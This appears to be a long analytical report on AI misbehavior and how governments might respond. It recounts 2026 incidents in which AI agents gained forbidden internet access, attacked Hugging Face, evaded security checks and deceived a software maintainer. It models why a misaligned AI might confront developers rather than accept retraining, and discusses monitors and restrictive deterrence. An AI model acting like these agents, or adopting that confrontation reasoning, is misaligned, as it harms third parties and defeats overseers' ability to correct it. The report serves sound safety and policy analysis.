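Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. Many rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models with words like "know", "want" and "pretend". They point out that the blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to meet the goal the researchers had given it. A model in that position may therefore only be following instructions.

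They also suggest that an alarming story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down may respond inconsistently to the conflicting instructions, and researchers may report that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might be just as inconsistent without worrying anyone.

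The comparison with acting is the most directly relevant to intent. An actor can play a gangster convincingly and improvise new crimes for the character, but an audience learns little from this about what the actor wants or does offstage. A language model can also play many roles, so its behavior in one fictional company may not predict its behavior elsewhere. This objection undermines inferring a lasting motive from a few runs.

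Ward and colleagues partly answer the complaint about language. If "intends an outcome" means that a system changes its behavior when someone guarantees that outcome, researchers can use the word without claiming that the system has a mind, and others can check whether it applies. The test also provides the kind of comparison between conditions that Summerfield and colleagues want. But a model playing a gangster might pass the test within the role-play, so the problem of roles remains.

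That problem matters less once a model has tools. Even if the model is only playing a role, its actions can have real consequences, and its owner will want to know how often this happens and what triggers it. Summerfield and colleagues do not deny that AI systems might scheme, and say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously. A year after their paper appeared, agents caused trouble in tests that were neither set in a fictional company nor designed to provoke it.

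### The break-in at Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI started in May 2026, when agents in training were given tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, at first to ask for files they could not reach. By May 26 some had gained internet access that their tasks did not allow, and an internal team noticed around the same time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

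The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the test run. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with instructions to break into a target program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

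On July 8 one of them set up a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents used it over the following days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 11 hundreds of them began targeting Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Between July 11 and July 13 they got into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service and downloaded four private collections of code. Many stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

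Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and determined the next day that it was probably the source, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI told the public on July 21. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

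Early accounts said the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR found that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many had already worked out the data they needed to submit, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face for getting around this check. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

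METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. It also warns that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that this model had taken part in the attack, so its account might be misleading.

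The agents often recognized that they were doing something wrong. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Agents often planned how to get past automated security checks but rarely planned how to hide from people.

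OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". "Unintended" is accurate about OpenAI, which did not want the break-in, but it could suggest that the agents stumbled into Hugging Face, when in fact they chose to go there and coordinated the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) more precisely calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

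### AISI's 122 test runs

On July 28, AISI found similar behavior in its own laboratory when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent).

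In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

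Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents had permission to use the internet, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, so agents wrongly concluded that they had to go beyond the test to solve them. But in some runs, agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI attributes the deception to persistence in pursuing the task.

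AISI could not determine when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. This is a real case of the problem in the story about Louis and his uncle. If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, it intended to deceive a character in an exercise and targeted a real person by mistake. An investigator judging the agent's malice would care about that difference, but the maintainer faced the same malicious code either way.

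### Malice, accident and harmful goals

Both incidents support the burglar's kind of intent. The agents pursued goals through harmful means, but neither investigation found signs that harm was the aim. Observers can explain much of what the agents did by assuming those goals, without settling whether the agents have minds. Accidental malfunction does not fit the evidence either, because the agents recruited other agents and invented people to vouch for them.

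Two questions can distinguish a harmful goal from both malice and accident: would the behavior continue if the actor already had what it was seeking, and what happens when defenders block its route?

| Cause of the harm | If it already had the information | If defenders closed its route |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile attacker | Attacks anyway, because damage is the aim | Looks for another route |
| Agent seeking information | Leaves the target alone | Looks for another route |
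| Faulty software | Carries on regardless | Stops |

There is good evidence on the second question. After OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found in early July, agents discovered new ones within days. Nobody tested the first question, which would have required giving the agents the scorer's code and seeing whether they still attacked Hugging Face. METR found one suggestive case, in which an agent that had assigned work to many of the others thought Hugging Face might be connected to the test's own systems. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which a hostile attacker would have had no reason to do, though its record ends soon afterward.

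To predict what an agent will do, an analyst needs to know its goals and beliefs, and assuming that it is hostile can mislead. A defender who expected sabotage would have prepared for deleted files, but one of OpenAI's agents chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines even though it could have. Assuming the wrong goal can also mislead. An analyst who thought each agent cared only about passing its own test would not have expected some of them to sacrifice their chances in experiments that helped the others.

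Attribution depends less on intent. A search for someone with a grudge against Hugging Face would not have led investigators to OpenAI, which had no reason to attack the company and did not know it had done so. Credentials revealed the connection. Knowing what the intruders were looking for could have narrowed the search, since few organizations run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym.

To hold someone responsible, investigators have to consider people's intentions as well as the agents'. No court can punish the agents, so the useful evidence concerns what OpenAI's staff knew, including the alert on June 27, and what they should have done about it. A lack of malice would not excuse a person who had behaved as the agents did, since many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. Similarly, Bob would owe Alice for her car even if he meant no harm.

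A single score for intent can't record these distinctions or show what OpenAI's agents were trying to obtain. An analyst who takes intent to mean hostility would give the agents a zero, the same score as a power failure, while one who takes it to mean persistence and planning might give them 0.8, the same as a foreign intelligence service.

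## Whether a misaligned AI can be deterred

A government that cannot tell what a rival intends can still try to influence what the rival decides. The United States and the Soviet Union did this throughout the Cold War through deterrence, which means preventing an act by persuading the actor that it will fail or bring the actor more harm than benefit. OpenAI's agents pursued goals in July and tried other methods when someone blocked the first ones, so a threat might conceivably have influenced them too. But most of the conditions that make threats work between states are only weakly met or absent for an AI system, and one of them conflicts with the way developers correct their models.

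### What a threat needs in order to work

Much of deterrence theory comes from three American scholars. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that every threat needs an accompanying promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. A gunman who orders someone to stop will get his way only if that person believes stopping is safer than running. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response to an act, from deterrence by denial, which persuades the actor that the act will fail. Robert Jervis, also a political scientist, studied how leaders misread one another. A threat can fail because the other side misunderstands it or thinks it is a bluff.

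Their work suggests five conditions for deterrence by punishment:

- defenders can identify who is responsible
- the actor values something that they can threaten
- the actor receives the threat and believes it
- the actor weighs costs before it acts
- the actor expects them to spare it if it complies.

An actor that meets these conditions will hold back if

value of complying > p × (value if punished) + (1 − p) × (value if successful)

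where p is the actor's own estimate of the chance of punishment. This simplifies matters by assuming that every attempt ends in either punishment or success.

Suppose a state wants a neighbor's island. It values its present position at 50, taking the island without a fight at 100, and losing a war over it at −100. If it sees a 40 percent chance that invading would lead to a losing war, and otherwise expects no fight, an invasion is worth (0.4 × −100) + (0.6 × 100), or 20, so it does not invade. If it sees only a 20 percent chance, an invasion is worth 60 and it attacks. It is deterred when it puts the chance of such a war above 25 percent.

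Suppose an AI system's goal differs from its developer's, and we score each outcome by how far it serves the system's goal. Acting against the developer and succeeding scores 100. If people catch the system, they retrain it to pursue something else, which scores 0. If it complies, the developer may still discover that their goals differ and retrain it, so the value of complying depends on how likely that is.

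| Actor | Complying | Punished | Successful | Chance of punishment that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 50 | −100 | 100 | Above 25% |
| AI system, 40% chance of retraining if it complies | 60 | 0 | 100 | Above 40% |
| AI system, 95% chance of retraining if it complies | 5 | 0 | 100 | Above 95% |
| AI system, certain of retraining if it complies | 0 | 0 | 100 | None |

In this example, threats work only if a disobedient system is more likely to be caught than an obedient one is to be retrained. A system that is certain to be retrained even if it obeys has nothing to lose by disobeying, so even a tiny chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. Its developer could make the threat more credible by promising not to retrain it if it obeys, but would then give up the main way of fixing it.

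Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a similar result for a system that earns the same reward at every step for as long as it runs. The system can cooperate and risk shutdown at each step, or it can confront the people in charge, pay a cost once and then run forever. Saklakov assumes that it values each step's reward 1 percent less than the one before. If the chance of shutdown is also 1 percent per step, then, counted in single steps' rewards,

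value of cooperating = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

value of confronting = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) − cost = 99 − cost

The system therefore gains by confronting people unless it loses more than about 49 steps' reward in doing so. If the chance of shutdown were 0.1 percent, cooperating would be worth about 91 steps' reward, and a loss of just over 8 would be enough to deter the system. Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which makes it look more attractive than it would be. If failure left the system with nothing, confrontation in the original example would need a slightly better than even chance of success to be worthwhile, even if it involved no other loss.

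### Which conditions an AI system meets

Deterrence requires a promise to spare an actor that obeys, and this is the condition AI developers are least able to meet. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a company has a strong commercial reason to shut down or reprogram even a partly misaligned system that has done no harm. If the system shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company would do better with a replacement that shares 80 percent. A system able to reason about its situation would expect to be replaced or reprogrammed even if it obeyed, so further threats would do little to deter it.

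It is also unclear what anyone could threaten to take away. The legal scholar Noam Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so neither fines nor imprisonment would obviously affect them. Developers could try to build in such values, but Kolt warns that an agent that valued its own money might have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown. An AI system may already value something else, but *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that even developers cannot read a system's preferences directly. A developer threatening an AI system would therefore have to guess what it valued, whereas Cold War governments knew that Soviet leaders valued their cities, armed forces and hold on power.

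Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) observe in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that for deterrence to work, an aggressor has to think it might get caught, so identifying the culprit matters. Satellites and nuclear forensics make an anonymous nuclear attack very difficult, but AI could help attackers hide where a cyberattack or an engineered disease came from. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were probably attacking Hugging Face.

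Even after a correct identification, defenders may not know whom to punish when many copies of a model act together. Deleting one copy does little harm to the others if they can keep pursuing the same goal, and some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chances of passing the test to help others. A developer could instead threaten to retrain the model, which would affect every copy the developer controls but not any that had escaped.

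A language model may not believe a threat. Developers routinely place models in invented situations, so a model might take the threat to be part of a test. Developers also give models false information by mistake. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) counts four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached real systems during exercises after being told that they had no internet access. Punishing one copy of a model also does not automatically deter other copies, because a new copy has no information about the punishment unless someone provides it through training or instructions.

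AI agents seem able to weigh options. Lemieux and Abouzeid, criminologists at Georgetown University, found agents in the 2026 incidents comparing routes and changing tactics. The harmful consequences they found all fell on developers, their partners and the victims, not on the agents. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when it had information that its target was off limits. This is encouraging, but the information contained no threat, so the result is better evidence for clear instructions than for deterrence.

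### Penalties in training

Developers already penalize unwanted behavior when they train a model, but this differs from classical deterrence, which requires the offender to anticipate punishment. Training adjusts the numbers that make up the model until it behaves differently, whether or not it anticipated the penalty. Lemieux and Abouzeid found no equivalent of that anticipation in the incidents they studied.

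Lemieux and Abouzeid see a closer parallel in what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend. For example, a drug dealer may keep selling but move indoors when police start patrolling the street. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized models for expressing bad intentions in their visible reasoning. The models learned to hide those intentions and kept misbehaving. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the resemblance does not prove a common cause, but it gives developers a practical reason to keep the evidence they use for monitoring separate from the behavior they penalize.

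Anthropic's Mythos 5 was more candid when it had information that nobody was observing it. A simple theory of deterrence would predict the opposite.

### The Los Alamos argument

Generous and colleagues wrote their paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They argue that existing defenses, planned over decades, cannot keep the country secure as AI improves. They list four ways deterrence might fail. In three, the opponent is human: an enemy makes a breakthrough that prevents the United States from retaliating, an attacker hides its identity, or AI makes a crisis escalate too quickly. In the fourth, the opponent is a powerful AI outside human control.

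They say a misaligned AI would be "a novel class of threat actor" that American defense planning has no clear way to deter. They think it is unlikely to share the incentives that make people respond to threats. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and obtain its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might no longer work on it.

They give few reasons for expecting the AI's incentives to be so different, and part of their description suggests otherwise. They call the system "self-preserving", so it would value its own survival, and someone could threaten that as long as its copies remained within reach. Its ability to spread is therefore a better explanation than strange motives for why military force would fail. An AI system still confined to its developer's computers is easy to threaten, but it is hard to deter because there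 is no promise to spare it.

Generous and colleagues make three recommendations, all of which would need legislation. The government should monitor AI systems closely, including by studying rogue behavior on a machine with no outside connections. It should prepare teams and equipment to deal with a system that has escaped. It should also publish less about how it detects malicious behavior, because developers train AI on that material. Generous and colleagues compare publishing it to handing an adversary American war plans.

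None of these measures is a threat, and secrecy even works against deterrence, since a system cannot take account of defenses it does not know about. A government would have to decide which defenses to advertise and which to hide, as it does with human enemies.

### Denial without fear

Denial can work even when it fails to deter an AI system, whereas a threat of punishment achieves nothing unless it deters. Access limits, isolation and monitoring can stop a system that does not care about its survival, does not believe its developer, or does not think ahead at all.

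These measures had mixed results in 2026. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's tests stopped the agent without threatening it. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI reported a hundredfold reduction in unwanted behavior when it used the same setup as for its products, although several safeguards changed at once, so nobody can tell which one mattered. But OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board four days after the company reset it.

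Between states, denial often works by discouraging an attempt. A general who expects an invasion to fail may never order it, because a failed invasion would weaken the general's own side. An AI system that expects to be retrained whether or not it makes an attempt loses nothing by failing, so strong defenses might not discourage it, and they would have to withstand every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Stopping the system after its first attempt is therefore as important as making each attempt difficult.

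Developers can also make compliance more attractive. OpenAI now rewards agents in training for stopping safely when they cannot complete a task. In July, agents given impossible tasks had no honest way to earn a reward. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend giving agents this option, along with tasks they can complete. Rewarding safe stopping relies on training, not a bargain, so developers can do it without knowing whether the agents understand promises.

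### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to create the conditions for deterrence that are now missing. They consider future AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and that can reason strategically and have at least moderate power in the world. They argue that under present law, such a system and the people around it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off at peace than in conflict, but each would do better by attacking, whatever the other did.

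One proposal is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People might then offer an AI system computing power for its own projects in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each side would value what it received more than what it gave up, and repeated trade would eventually be worth more than defeating the other side. The effect on one side's choices can be illustrated with hypothetical payoffs.

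| One side's choice | If the other side holds back | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | 1 |
| Hold back, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Hold back, with trade | 6 | 0 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. With trade, a side that expects peace does best by holding back, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. With these numbers, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

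Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler proposals. Imposing legal duties on AI systems and punishing violations would fail because the systems would have nothing to lose. Giving them a basic right not to be shut down would fail because people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more powerful, and because any gain to one side would be a loss to the other. A general peace treaty would not work because nobody would be left to sue if one side destroyed the other. Small contracts avoid that problem. Once a system had property and a continuing business, courts could also deter it by threatening fines.

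*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* objects that people could not enforce any such arrangement against an AI system much more capable than they are. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade would stay valuable for longer than many expect. Even an AI system that did every task better than people might find it worthwhile to pay them for the less valuable ones, so that it could spend its own time on more valuable work. That gives a powerful system a reason to trade, but no court could make it keep the agreement if it later decided not to.

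Salib and Goldstein's objection to a right against shutdown also applies in part to property rights, because a legislature that lets AI systems own property can later confiscate it. They can answer that people would then lose the benefits of trade. This is plausible for a society that already depends on trade with AI systems, but the threat of losing that trade gives less protection to the first system that accepts an offer.

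*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further. It argues that AI systems forced to accept human values will pretend to do so while plotting a takeover, and that they need legal personhood and protection from any interference they have not agreed to. That protection would rule out retraining a misaligned system without its consent. Even if coercion encourages deception, it would be reckless to give up the ability to correct a system before anyone could establish what it wanted.

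A developer could try a more limited deal without changing the law. It might offer a system some computing time for a harmless project if the system revealed that its goals differed from the developer's. The developer would then learn about a flaw its tests might have missed. However, the system could not enforce the promise, and the developer would have the strongest reason to retrain it right after it admitted this. The reward might also encourage systems to falsely claim to be misaligned.

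### The debate about terrorists

Deterrence theorists have already studied opponents who seemed impossible to deter. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes successive waves of research, beginning with nuclear weapons after the Second World War. Scholars identify a wave after September 11, 2001, that focused on whether terrorists and "rogue" states could be deterred. Attackers who plan to die are hard to deter with threats of death, and President George W. Bush argued in 2002 that the promise of massive retaliation meant nothing to terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend.

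The opposing argument was that a terrorist network includes many people besides the attacker. Financiers want to keep their money, leaders often want to stay alive, and governments that shelter a group have territory to lose. Defenders can threaten these people even if they cannot threaten the attacker. They can also protect likely targets, which may discourage a group that cares about success and has few trained members to spare.

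Like a suicide bomber, an AI agent that expects to be deleted may be hard to deter directly, but it depends on a developer, a company that rents out computing power and often a customer, all of whom respond to fines and lawsuits. Terrorist financiers usually know what they are paying for, whereas a developer may not know that its system is misaligned. Punishing the developer can make it more careful, but the developer has no harmful plan to abandon. An AI system that had obtained its own money and computers would no longer depend on anyone who could be sued.

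### "Superintelligence Strategy"

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI is meant to deter states. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, identifies three sources of danger: rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI systems that escape control. For rival states, it describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

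Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would probably threaten to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent danger to its survival, by means that could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. A state that expected this would have less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and his coauthors think these threats could restrain everyone if there were also measures to keep the situation stable.

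States meet the conditions for deterrence much better than AI systems do. They have known locations, they value their data centers, and they can negotiate about what would trigger an attack. But sabotage is a milder punishment than nuclear war, so it has to be more certain. If the state in the earlier example valued a sabotaged project at 30 instead of −100, the chance of punishment would have to exceed about 71 percent, rather than 25 percent, to deter it.

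For the threat of sabotage to deter a dangerous AI project, intelligence agencies would have to notice the project in time, which is a difficult task. Progress in AI is harder to detect than a missile launch because it can come from a better training method that leaves no visible trace. A rival might also copy its model to other data centers before anyone attacked. And a state that stopped its project might still expect sabotage unless it was confident that others could see it had stopped.

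Generous and colleagues say nobody knows at what point states would attack over AI, or how far a conflict might escalate after a strike on a rival's AI infrastructure. A lead of several months could bring such a large advantage that a government would feel pressure to strike early. They also ask whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war, and recommend agreements on these questions before a crisis.

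MAIM could still reduce the risk of losing control, because a country that fears sabotage may build its most dangerous systems more slowly or not at all. The threat of sabotage works only by influencing the people who decide whether to take that risk. Once a system had escaped, bombing the data center where it ran might stop it, but that would be denial, and it would be too late for the threat to influence anyone's decision.

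MAIM also covers only risks that look like a bid for dominance. As Lemieux and Abouzeid note, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after only a partial fix, and no foreign government had reason to treat those tests as a threat to its survival. A penalty for ignoring warnings might have led the company's staff to keep the tests paused, but that kind of deterrence is ordinary regulation and doesn't require a theory about what the agents feared.

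## How national risk registers treat dangers that have no attacker

Governments plan for floods, which nobody can deter, alongside terrorist attacks. Many keep a national risk register, a ranked list of serious dangers with the likelihood and impact of each. British officials plot river flooding and terrorist attacks in public places on the same chart, using the same scales. They could add loss of control of AI to that chart without first deciding whether a machine can be an adversary.

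### How British officials score a risk

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, published on July 14, 2026, has 95 entries, of which 87 are separate risks and 8 are linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each entry, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

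Officials then estimate the scenario's likelihood in one of two ways, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). For non-malicious risks, such as accidents and severe weather, they use data, models and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism, they weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of likely targets, and they look only two years ahead because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

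Singer's two factors are intent and capability, and vulnerability comes from the wider risk formula. The published method has no equation for combining the three, but both approaches produce a percentage, which officials convert to a score from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | Moderate |
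| 4 | 5 to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score combines harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behavior, security, the environment and international relations. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that the likelihood and impact scales are both logarithmic. A risk that scores 3 for likelihood is about five times as likely as one that scores 2. Officials also rate their confidence in each score and draw lines from each point on the chart to show uncertainty.

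### Two ways to lose the water supply

In one new entry for 2026, an attacker gets into a water company's systems, and the company can no longer see or control what those systems are doing. Recovery could take several months. To estimate the likelihood, officials have to judge whether anyone wants to do this, whether they have the skill, and how well the companies are protected. They put it at 5 to 25 percent over two years and rate the impact as moderate, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

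Another entry covers accidental failure of the water infrastructure. With no attacker to assess, officials can work from past failures and models of the network. In 2026 they raised its impact rating to catastrophic because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a commentary for business-continuity professionals, notes that officials also rate its likelihood as high, which in the register means 5 to 25 percent.

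The accident therefore ranks above the attack. Their equal likelihood scores are slightly misleading, though, because the attack's score covers two years and the accident's covers five. If the chance is the same every year, a 5 to 25 percent chance over those periods works out to about 2.5 to 13 percent a year for the attack and only about 1 to 6 percent a year for the accident. An attack could be more than twice as likely as an accident in any given year and still get the same score.

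### Where AI appears

The British government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem, like climate change, that gradually erodes the country's economy, security or way of life. The National Risk Register concentrates on acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, so officials assess chronic risks separately. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of them.

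The analysis has a chapter on AI that covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the market power of large technology companies. It warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it has no scenario in which people lose control of a system. A diagram connects AI to seven other dangers. Five of the connections involve people using AI to do harm, such as by designing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and the other two concern inequality and the power of technology companies. Most of the diagram covers misuse, although the analysis as a whole includes dangers without an attacker, such as climate change, as well as terrorism and state threats.

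AI also appears in the register as something that makes acute risks worse. Whenever officials update it, they must provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks affect the acute risks they oversee. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and easier for less skilled people to carry out.

The new events that the guide describes include a widespread digital failure, based partly on the global IT outage of July 2024, but not loss of control. In February 2026, a member of Parliament had asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios.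 He did not describe the scenarios, their likelihood or how DSIT assessed them.

Accidents and natural hazards make up much of the national register, so the lack of an attacker cannot explain why it leaves out loss of control. A likelier reason is that the register focuses on sudden, near-term events. Asked about climate tipping points, Jarvis (2025) answered in *Climate Change* that the register concentrates on discrete emergencies likely to occur within two to five years.

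### Which method would apply

If officials added loss of control to the national register, they would probably class it as non-malicious, because they define malicious threats as coming from "malign actors who seek to do us harm". They could list it beside the technological failure of a major bank, which is already in the 2025 edition. They would assess it over five years.

This would be simple but not entirely satisfactory. Officials assess malicious risks over a shorter period because those risks change quickly, and AI does too. In March 2026 a DSIT minister told Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). An estimate based on past equipment failures would also leave out a system's attempts to find ways around its safeguards. If a person did this, officials would consider it under capability.

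Passive loss of control fits better among the chronic risks. If a finance ministry slowly loses the ability to check its AI forecasts, there may never be a day when it needs an emergency response. The government considers probabilities less useful for problems like this, which last a long time and affect whole systems. Instead, officials review the evidence, hold workshops on possible futures and map how one risk could affect another. They can do this for loss of control without inventing a likelihood. However, a minister could not tell from this work whether to spend the next million pounds on AI or on flood defenses.

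### Scoring something that has not happened

To include active loss of control as an acute risk, officials would first need a reasonable worst case. They are supposed to exclude highly unlikely versions, but that requires some idea of how likely each version is. If they allowed only events with a precedent, they might choose something like the July break-in at Hugging Face. They could score that today, but they would learn little from the score about the catastrophic cases for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control".

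For a catastrophic case, officials would have to rely on expert opinion. Suppose three experts put the chance of such a case in the next five years at 0.1, 0.5 and 20 percent. The average, about 6.9 percent, scores 4, while the middle estimate, 0.5 percent, scores 2. Officials would have no strong reason to prefer either score, even though a risk that scores 4 is about 25 times as likely as one that scores 2.

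Officials could show this disagreement on the chart. For the new digital outage risk, the likelihood already ranges from 1 percent to over 25 percent, and the impact from moderate to catastrophic. But officials can base that scenario on an actual outage. For catastrophic loss of control, the lines might cross most of the chart, which would reflect the disagreement accurately but wouldn't help anyone set priorities.

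The scales would also obscure large differences at their ends. Any chance below 0.2 percent scores 1, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. No impact can score more than 5, so a permanent loss of control over very powerful systems would get the same impact score as a pandemic.

Familiar hazards can be hard to score too. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* notes that in some places, floods that used to come once in a hundred years now come once in three. Before 2023, officials based their worst-case pandemic on an illness like influenza. Since COVID-19, they have broadened their planning to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. They had recognized the danger for years but planned for too narrow a version of it. They could make the same mistake with AI, for instance by planning for a system that someone can find and switch off when the real one has spread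 to many computers.

### Swiss, Dutch and American methods

Some governments use different likelihood scales for dangers with and without an attacker. In its 2020 national risk analysis, Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection estimated how often accidents and natural hazards would occur, but rated deliberate acts by plausibility. It plotted the two groups on separate charts.

The Dutch government's 2009 guide to national risk assessment rated the likelihood of hazards in percentages and the likelihood of malicious acts in words. The lowest verbal rating was for acts that analysts had no concrete sign of and could not imagine happening, and the highest was for acts that concrete signs suggested would happen.

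Both governments designed these ratings for attacks, but the ratings would suit loss of control better than a frequency would. An analyst can reasonably call a catastrophic case conceivable without claiming to know that it happens once in 500 years. But a rating of "conceivable" is hard to compare with a 3 percent chance of a flood.

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment sorted 23 kinds of event into three classes: natural, such as hurricanes and pandemics; technological or accidental, such as dam failures and chemical spills; and adversarial, such as terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks appeared only in the adversarial class, and AI did not appear. If an AI agent had broken into a company's computers without anyone telling it to, analysts would have had to choose between classing the event as an accident, because of its cause, and as a cyberattack, because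 of its effects. Analysts who use NIST's forms face much the same choice.

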